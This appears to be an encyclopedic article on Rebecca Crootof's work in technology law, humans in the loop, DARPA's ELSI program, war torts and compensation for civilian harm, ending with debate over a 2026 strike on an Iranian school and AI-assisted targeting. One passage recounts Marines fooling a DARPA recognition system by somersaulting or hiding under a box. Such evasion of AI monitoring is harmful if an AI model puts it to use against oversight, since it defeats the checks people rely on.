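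### The law of the horse

The standard objection to treating technology law as its own subject is that it is only torts, contracts and other fields applied to machines. In a 1996 talk, the federal judge Frank Easterbrook compared the law of cyberspace to a "law of the horse". Many cases involve horse sales, horse racing or people kicked by horses, but he argued that a course collecting them would teach less law than ordinary courses in property and torts, even to a future horse trader. He added that lawyers know little about computers and that their predictions about them are usually wrong.

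Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in 1999 that cyberspace did teach something general, namely that design controls behavior much as law does. For example, no law forbids stealing skyscrapers, because nobody can carry one off. Jotwell's review of "Structuring Techlaw" opened with this dispute, by then more than twenty years old.

Crootof and Ard agree with Easterbrook that nobody needs a separate law for every new machine. They think both men overlooked a middle ground, the study of how law deals with technologies in general. A lawyer who meets artificial intelligence only in patent law, or only in criminal sentencing, has to start from scratch on problems that people in other fields have already worked on. Health law and environmental law also cut across the traditional fields, and law schools teach them as subjects in their own right.

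"The Internet of Torts" gives each side some support. Nearly all its proposals extend doctrines familiar to first-year students, as Easterbrook would expect. But its central problem is easy to miss from inside one field, because a notice in the contract defeats several of the tort claims. The authors have a weaker answer to the charge of dilettantism. Comparing drones with railroads and gene editing takes some knowledge of all three, and they concede that a general course cannot cover each subject in detail.

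### Humans in the loop

Automated decisions are a good test of whether the same problem appears in unrelated fields. An algorithm may make a bad decision about a patient, a defendant or a military target, and in each case lawmakers are tempted to require that a person take part in the decision.

In "Cyborg Justice" (2019), Crootof argued that pairing judges with AI could magnify the weaknesses of both, since judges may trust the software too much or too little. It could also keep the law from adapting, a problem she called "technological-legal lock-in". Common law judges adjust rules slightly as they apply them to new cases, and a rule is harder to adjust once programmers have turned it into software.

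"Humans in the Loop" (2023), which she wrote with the law professors Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price II, extends the argument beyond courts. A human in the loop is a person who takes part in a particular decision made with an automated system, not the engineer who designed it. The three warn against what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists, familiar to engineers since the 1950s, of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A lawmaker in this trap expects that adding a person to a machine will simply add the person's strengths.

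But combining people and machines creates new problems. A doctor who has seen the software be right many times may stop checking it, or lose the skill to check it. Someone who has to take over in an emergency may not know what the machine was doing. A reviewer can also slow the system down and bring back the human biases the system was supposed to remove.

Lawmakers also tend not to say what the person is for. The article identifies nine roles:

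- **Corrective:** catching errors or bias, or adapting a decision to the situation.
- **Resilience:** stopping the system or taking over when it fails.
- **Justificatory:** giving reasons for the decision.
- **Dignitary:** sparing people the indignity of having a machine alone decide about them.
- **Accountability:** being someone to hold liable or to blame.
- **Stand-in:** showing that somebody has done something about the problem, or representing human values.
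- **Friction:** slowing decisions down.
- **"Warm body":** keeping a job for a human.
- **Interface:** helping people deal with the system.

These roles can conflict. Someone who is there to catch errors needs time, information and the authority to overrule the machine, while someone who is there to take the blame needs none of these. Crootof had already noticed in 2019 how easily blame falls on the nearest person. She cited the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of Crootof's examples was a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas that, less than an hour into the shuttle's first day, stood still while a delivery truck backed into it. A human driver would probably have backed up, but a city spokesman said that the shuttle had done what it was supposed to do and that the truck should have stopped.

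The authors ask lawmakers to decide which role they want the person to play, and then to regulate the person and the machine together so that the person can play it. Depending on the role, this might mean rules on training, workload or screen design. This takes far more work than writing one sentence that requires human review. It is easier for some roles than others, because a regulator can count the errors a reviewer catches but has no obvious way to measure dignity.

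### A year at DARPA

In 2024 Crootof had a chance to raise such questions while engineers were still developing the technology. She was DARPA's first ELSI visiting scholar and a special assistant to the agency's director, according to Richmond Law. ELSI stands for the ethical, legal and societal implications of a technology, which researchers are meant to consider while they develop it. The term became familiar through the Human Genome Project, which set aside part of its budget for such research. The approach is attractive because a team can change an early design cheaply, while a legal review of a finished weapon may come too late to change much.

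Part of her job was to explain ELSI. DARPA's podcast ran the episodes "Introducing ELSI" in April 2024 and "Integrating ELSI" in May. In July she spoke to a society of engineers, and in December she spoke to a military training conference about preparing people to work with AI.

DARPA's ASIMOV program tries to measure how ethically difficult a situation would be for an autonomous military system. It included an ELSI group to advise its researchers, though it is not clear how much Crootof had to do with that.

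There is little public evidence of what the advice changed. Crootof's list of publications includes no study of her year at the agency, and outsiders would have trouble seeing success anyway, because a program manager who drops a bad idea early has no reason to announce it. She kept the title of emeritus scholar in 2025, which suggests that the agency was pleased with her but doesn't show whether any device turned out differently.

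### The coursebook

Crootof may have more influence through teaching. The University of Richmond's *A new framework for understanding technology law* (September 3, 2026) announced *Technology Law* as the first open access coursebook on the subject. She and Ard, her coauthor, had taught technology law for years without finding a book that treated it as a field of its own. Their book is free to read, and other teachers may adapt it. Before the announcement, they had put draft chapters online and invited comments.

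In a description reproduced by the Living Library, the authors present *Technology Law* as a book for all students, whatever their career plans or experience with technology. It teaches the method of "Structuring Techlaw" step by step, with discussion questions and exercises. The authors apply the method to railroads, smartphones and teleporters to show that it does not depend on any particular technology. A teleporter would make it easier to move troops or refugees, but it would also put gas stations out of business and defeat border controls. Regulators worried about disease might learn from sixteenth-century shipping.

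The book also disputes the common complaint that law cannot keep up with technology. It argues that people believe this because they notice only the hard cases, while the legal system handles most inventions with little trouble.

Cohen (2023) borrowed the word "techlaw" from Crootof and Ard for an article on internet law and called it a "useful neologism". But in 2023 Crootof said that technology law was "not a recognized common subject taught in law schools". When the book came out, she told the university that instructors "from around the world" had accepted the authors' offer of teaching materials. She did not say how many, or whether they were using the materials for a whole course or only for a few exercises.

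## Making states pay for accidents in war, 2018 to 2026

Crootof's 2016 proposal covered only autonomous weapons, and only attacks that violated the law of war. Over the next six years she dropped both conditions, so that states would pay regardless of the weapon used and even if nobody had broken a rule. She tried out the idea of liability without a violation by applying it to hacking.

### Harm without a violation

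In 2014 hackers broke into Sony Pictures, which was about to release a satire about killing North Korea's leader. They published unreleased films, executives' emails and employees' medical records. Experts estimated the direct damage at $80 million. The United States blamed North Korea, and President Obama called the hack "cybervandalism", but the government never claimed that it violated international law. In *International Cybertorts*, Crootof (2018) suggested that governments were avoiding the word "unlawful" because using it would set a precedent that applied to their own hackers.

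Crootof proposed calling the Sony hack an "international cybertort", meaning an act carried out through computers or networks, or against them, that does significant harm across a border. The act itself can be lawful, just as driving is lawful but a driver who hits somebody may have to pay. International law has some precedents for making states pay for harm they cause abroad. In 1941 a tribunal held, in a dispute over a Canadian smelter, that no state may use its territory in a way that causes injury by fumes in another. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage it does on the ground.

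A government that suffers such a hack can now either do little or retaliate, and retaliation may start a worse conflict. Liability would let it demand money without arguing over whether the hack was lawful. Crootof admitted that North Korea was never likely to pay Sony, but answered that people who win ordinary lawsuits often cannot collect either. She added that a victim can still shame a state that refuses to pay, though she accepted that this has less effect on a state that is already an outcast.

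In a footnote she added that some of her argument about autonomous weapons might extend to all accidents in armed conflict.

### A gap in the law of war itself

Crootof made that argument in full in 2022, in a second article called "War Torts". She now wrote that the law of war has "a built-in accountability gap" for all weapons, because nobody is liable for lawful, unintended harm to civilians, however many people it kills.

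Margulies (2023) explains in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that an army can make preventable mistakes without violating the law. Attackers only have to take "feasible" precautions. If planners have only blurry video because the army mismanaged its supply of better equipment, they cannot fix that on the day of the strike. They break no rule unless a reasonable commander would have found the video too unclear to use. A commander may also rely on an intelligence service that has mistaken an ordinary man for a terrorist leader, because nobody in the field can recheck every name.

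Under war torts, the state would have to compensate civilians harmed by its forces whether or not the attack was lawful. Crootof's reasons for making the state pay are much the same as in 2016. In *Frameworks for Accountability*, a 2023 critique, Abraham, a law lecturer at University College London, also lists the state's ability to spread the cost. Covering lawful attacks also avoids a long argument about legality.

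According to Abraham, Crootof doubts that liability would directly make states more careful. She expects indirect effects, partly because claims would produce better information about how civilians come to harm.

### One strike under both systems

Suppose an air force bombs a warehouse that its records list as a militia's arms depot. The militia left a year ago and a furniture maker has moved in, so the bombing kills three workers. The crew and the commander had good reason to trust the records.

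| Route | What the relatives need | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| War crimes prosecution | Somebody who acted willfully | Nothing, since nobody did |
| State responsibility | A violation, and a government willing to press the claim | Nothing if the precautions were adequate |
| Suit in the attacker's courts | A way around military immunity | Usually nothing |
| Voluntary payment | The attacker's goodwill | Perhaps some money, but no right to it |
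| War torts under negligence | Proof that somebody was careless with the records | Payment, if they can get the evidence |
| War torts under strict liability | Proof that this air force's bomb killed the workers | Payment |

Even a proven violation may not help the relatives much. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for unlawful acts in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and in 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay Congo $325 million. As Abraham explains, the court regards injured people as the ultimate beneficiaries but gives them no right to claim or receive payment directly. The court also did not explain how it calculated the total, which one of its judges described as "snatched from thin air".

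Present law can also treat neighbors differently for reasons that mean little to them. In *Remarks by Brian L. Cox* (2023), Cox cites an example from the lawyer Emanuela-Chiara Gillard. If an army unlawfully targets a house and the same attack destroys the house next door as permissible collateral damage, only the first owner is due compensation, although both need a new home.

The negligence standard in the table requires evidence that the military holds. In *Mistakes in War* (2024), Hathaway and Khan studied American investigations of civilian casualties and identified problems including inadequate video, incomplete strike logs and units that investigate themselves. The furniture maker's relatives could hardly prove carelessness from such records, which is a strong practical argument for strict liability.

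### Designing the regime

Crootof left most of the details for a second article. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) sets out the choices that drafters would face, to make victims more likely to receive compensation.

They would first have to decide where the relatives take their claim. She considers five possibilities:

- **An international tribunal** could hold hearings and publicly establish what happened, but it would probably be slow.
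- **A claims commission** can process thousands of similar claims together.
- **A victims' fund** could pay without a finding against anybody, so the money might come sooner but without any admission.
- **A domestic court** already exists, but if it belongs to the attacking state it may be reluctant to rule against its own air force.
- **A hybrid** would combine some of these, for example a fund for most claims and a tribunal for disputed ones.

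States already create special bodies to handle claims from particular wars, and Crootof cites the proposed International Claims Commission for Ukraine as an example. She thinks these bodies help, but mainly victims who have political support, so the furniture maker's relatives would need enough governments to care about their war.

Drafters would also have to decide whether the injured people or their government may claim compensation, a question Abraham points out the 2022 article left open. The choice matters a great deal if the government invited the air force in, because it would then have a strong reason not to claim. If one ally supplied the outdated record and another dropped the bomb, drafters would also have to decide whether the relatives could sue either ally for the full amount.

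Drafters would still have to decide how serious the harm must be and how to handle proof of causation. Three deaths are clearly serious enough, but a shop's loss of a month's trade may not be. In her article on hacking, Crootof asked whether the threshold for "significant" harm should be a thousand dollars or ten million, and left states to work it out through the claims they bring. Causation is hard to prove if two air forces were bombing the same city. In occupied territory, the International Court of Justice puts most of the burden of proof on the occupying state, and a similar rule could help here.

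Defenses need particular care. The law professor Oren Gross has proposed that a state with poor cybersecurity should bear part of its own loss. In the warehouse case, a similar rule might reduce the payment to the workers' relatives because the militia had stored weapons among civilians. The last choice is the remedy, which might be money alone or money with an official acknowledgment.

Strict liability and a right for victims to bring their own claims look like the best choices for getting compensation to victims, but they are also the terms states are least likely to accept.

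### Objections

The most obvious objection is that states will not sign. The special claims bodies show that governments accept the principle of paying for war damage, but it is easier for them to support a commission that will make Russia pay than one that may make them pay. Crootof also argues that avoiding accidents is in a military's own interest, which is a good reason to be careful but does not explain why a state would let foreigners sue it.

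Others may worry that states will treat payment as a license to harm. Crootof thought that, in cyberspace, states would most readily accept a rule letting them do anything international law does not forbid, as long as they paid for the damage. She conceded in a footnote that liability might encourage "efficient breaches", where a state breaks a rule because paying is cheaper than obeying it. Her general answer, in the 2022 article, is that war torts would not replace war crimes, so a guilty commander could still go to prison even if the state paid. The worry seems misplaced for lawful strikes, because states may already carry them out without paying.

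Rich states would still have an advantage, because they could treat compensation as one more cost of a campaign, while a poor state fighting on its own territory might face claims it could not pay. If awards were based on lost earnings, as they often are in domestic courts, states would also owe the least for killing poor people. A fixed sum for each death would solve that problem, but rich states would still have their advantage.

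Abraham's objection is more fundamental. Crootof reasons that people may lawfully keep a dog, build a reservoir or put on fireworks and still have to pay if somebody gets hurt, so a state that lawfully drops a bomb can owe compensation too. Abraham replies that war is a different moral and legal sphere, because its rules permit some injuries that would be wrongs in peacetime. Requiring compensation for all of them would treat the same death as both permissible collateral damage and a wrong. Abraham would limit compensation to violations of the laws of war and keep the claims between states.

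Crootof suggests running two systems side by side, one to determine fault and one to pay compensation regardless of fault. Abraham calls this "apt", and it does seem to remove most of the contradiction, since a payment from a no-fault fund doesn't imply that anyone did wrong. Under Abraham's own solution, the furniture maker's relatives receive nothing.

Liability might also deter lawful operations, including ones that protect civilians. Abraham has studied whether possible tort claims affect whether and how states fight, and the findings support Crootof's doubts about direct deterrence. This makes the objection less worrying, but it also weakens the case for war torts as a way to prevent accidents, leaving a stronger case for them as a way to compensate people.

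Margulies proposes a way to try to prevent accidents without a new treaty. Existing law requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and Margulies reads this as a duty on the whole state, covering training, equipment and intelligence as well as the decisions of the person planning a strike. States could meet this duty by publishing a policy's expected effects on civilians, giving reasons for the policy and inviting comments from outside groups. Governments would find this much easier to accept than lawsuits, but victims would get no money.

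### Human soldiers make mistakes too

In a 2023 article, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller used the same gap to defend autonomous weapons. Nobody is guilty of a war crime if a soldier destroys a civilian vehicle honestly believing it is an enemy tank, or if a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions. Heller therefore argued that the gap left by autonomous weapons should worry people only if it is larger than the one human soldiers already leave. He expected it to be smaller because machines would misidentify fewer targets.

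Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the existing gap is real but sees no reason to tolerate it. Bo also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison. Militaries publish too little about human error to provide a baseline, and a machine's accuracy on test data may not carry over to a new battlefield. Human and machine error are also hard to separate, because people choose the data and write the target profiles, and the software then influences what other people decide. According to press reports that Bo cites, Israeli personnel sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target suggested by the Lavender system, mostly checking that the target was a man.

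Heller's argument is a problem for Crootof's 2016 article, which singled out autonomous weapons, but it supports her 2022 one. If human soldiers leave the same gap, there is little reason to compensate only the victims of machines. Crootof agrees with Bo that the gap is not inevitable, but Bo wants to rethink criminal responsibility, with more attention to people who fail to supervise a system and to the risks they could have foreseen. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (2026), Scharf and Bazzy also prefer criminal law to strict liability, and would have courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" for whom a commander can answer. These proposals might allow courts to convict a reckless commander, but they would not help the relatives in the warehouse case unless somebody was guilty.

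### The strike on an Iranian school

In April 2026 Crootof returned to the subject in a Lawfare article, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, after an apparent American strike on an elementary school in Iran. She dates the strike to March and says it killed at least 175 people, mainly schoolgirls. Marijan (2026), in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, gives a figure of at least 157.

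Many people suspected AI. Days before the strike, the Pentagon had quarreled publicly with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude Gov, an AI model for defense work. Crootof thought insufficient or inappropriate data had probably caused the mistake. Marijan writes that later reporting points to outdated intelligence rather than AI itself. The strike therefore resembles the warehouse case more than a case of a robot choosing its own victims.

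Crootof blamed the way the Pentagon selects targets for civilian deaths in American strikes. In Afghanistan, strikes killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. In both cases, she wrote, operators had interpreted ambiguous information as confirming what they expected to see. A study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. It also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence could explain both trends, but the finding still counts against the idea that protecting civilians makes an army less effective.

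The Pentagon had begun to act on such findings. In August 2022 it published a plan to reduce civilian harm, and it later hired about 166 people to carry it out. According to Crootof, the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth scrapped the policies, eliminated the jobs and closed the new institutions. She thinks the schoolgirls "paid the price". The program was meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but it is hard to know whether its staff would have caught this one. Crootof wrote before the investigation had finished.

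She also rejected two commonly suggested safeguards, one of which was keeping a human in the loop. Her 2023 article with Kaminski and Price had already questioned that idea. The crew of the *Vincennes* were in the loop when they shot down flight 655, but they trusted the computer and mistook the airliner for a fighter about half its size. Software can be just as easy to mislead. In a DARPA test, eight Marines got past a system trained to recognize Marines by somersaulting, hiding under a cardboard box or, in one case, pretending to be a fir tree.

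The other safeguard is the company that supplies the AI. According to Crootof, Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labeling Claude Gov a supply chain risk. She considers this a punishment meant to discourage other companies from objecting. She thinks such a warning deserves to be believed because contractors seldom admit that a product is unreliable, since they want the next contract and do not bear the cost of defects. But companies can't be relied on to give such warnings when doing so can lose them business.

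Marijan gives AI more of the blame. The United States struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and there were strong signs that it used AI to help find them. At that pace, Marijan argues, a person may formally approve a strike without a real chance to question it. The article also names Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in Iraq in 2024. The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars identified al-Rawi as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged AI-assisted targeting.

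Marijan and Crootof agree more than their titles suggest, since Crootof also warns that AI lets a military make the same mistakes faster and on a larger scale. But "Blame the Pentagon, Not AI" tends to obscure Marijan's point about speed. The Pentagon chose a pace for the campaign that AI helped make possible, and even if the school was on the list because of an old record, that pace may have left nobody time to check it.

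Crootof ended by calling again for compensation, though she admitted this felt like "shouting into the wind". She hopes legal liability would be harder for a careless leader to remove than a Pentagon program was. That is probably true of a treaty the United States had already joined. Under strict liability, the families in Iran could claim compensation without waiting to learn whether the mistake came from a person, a database or an AI model.
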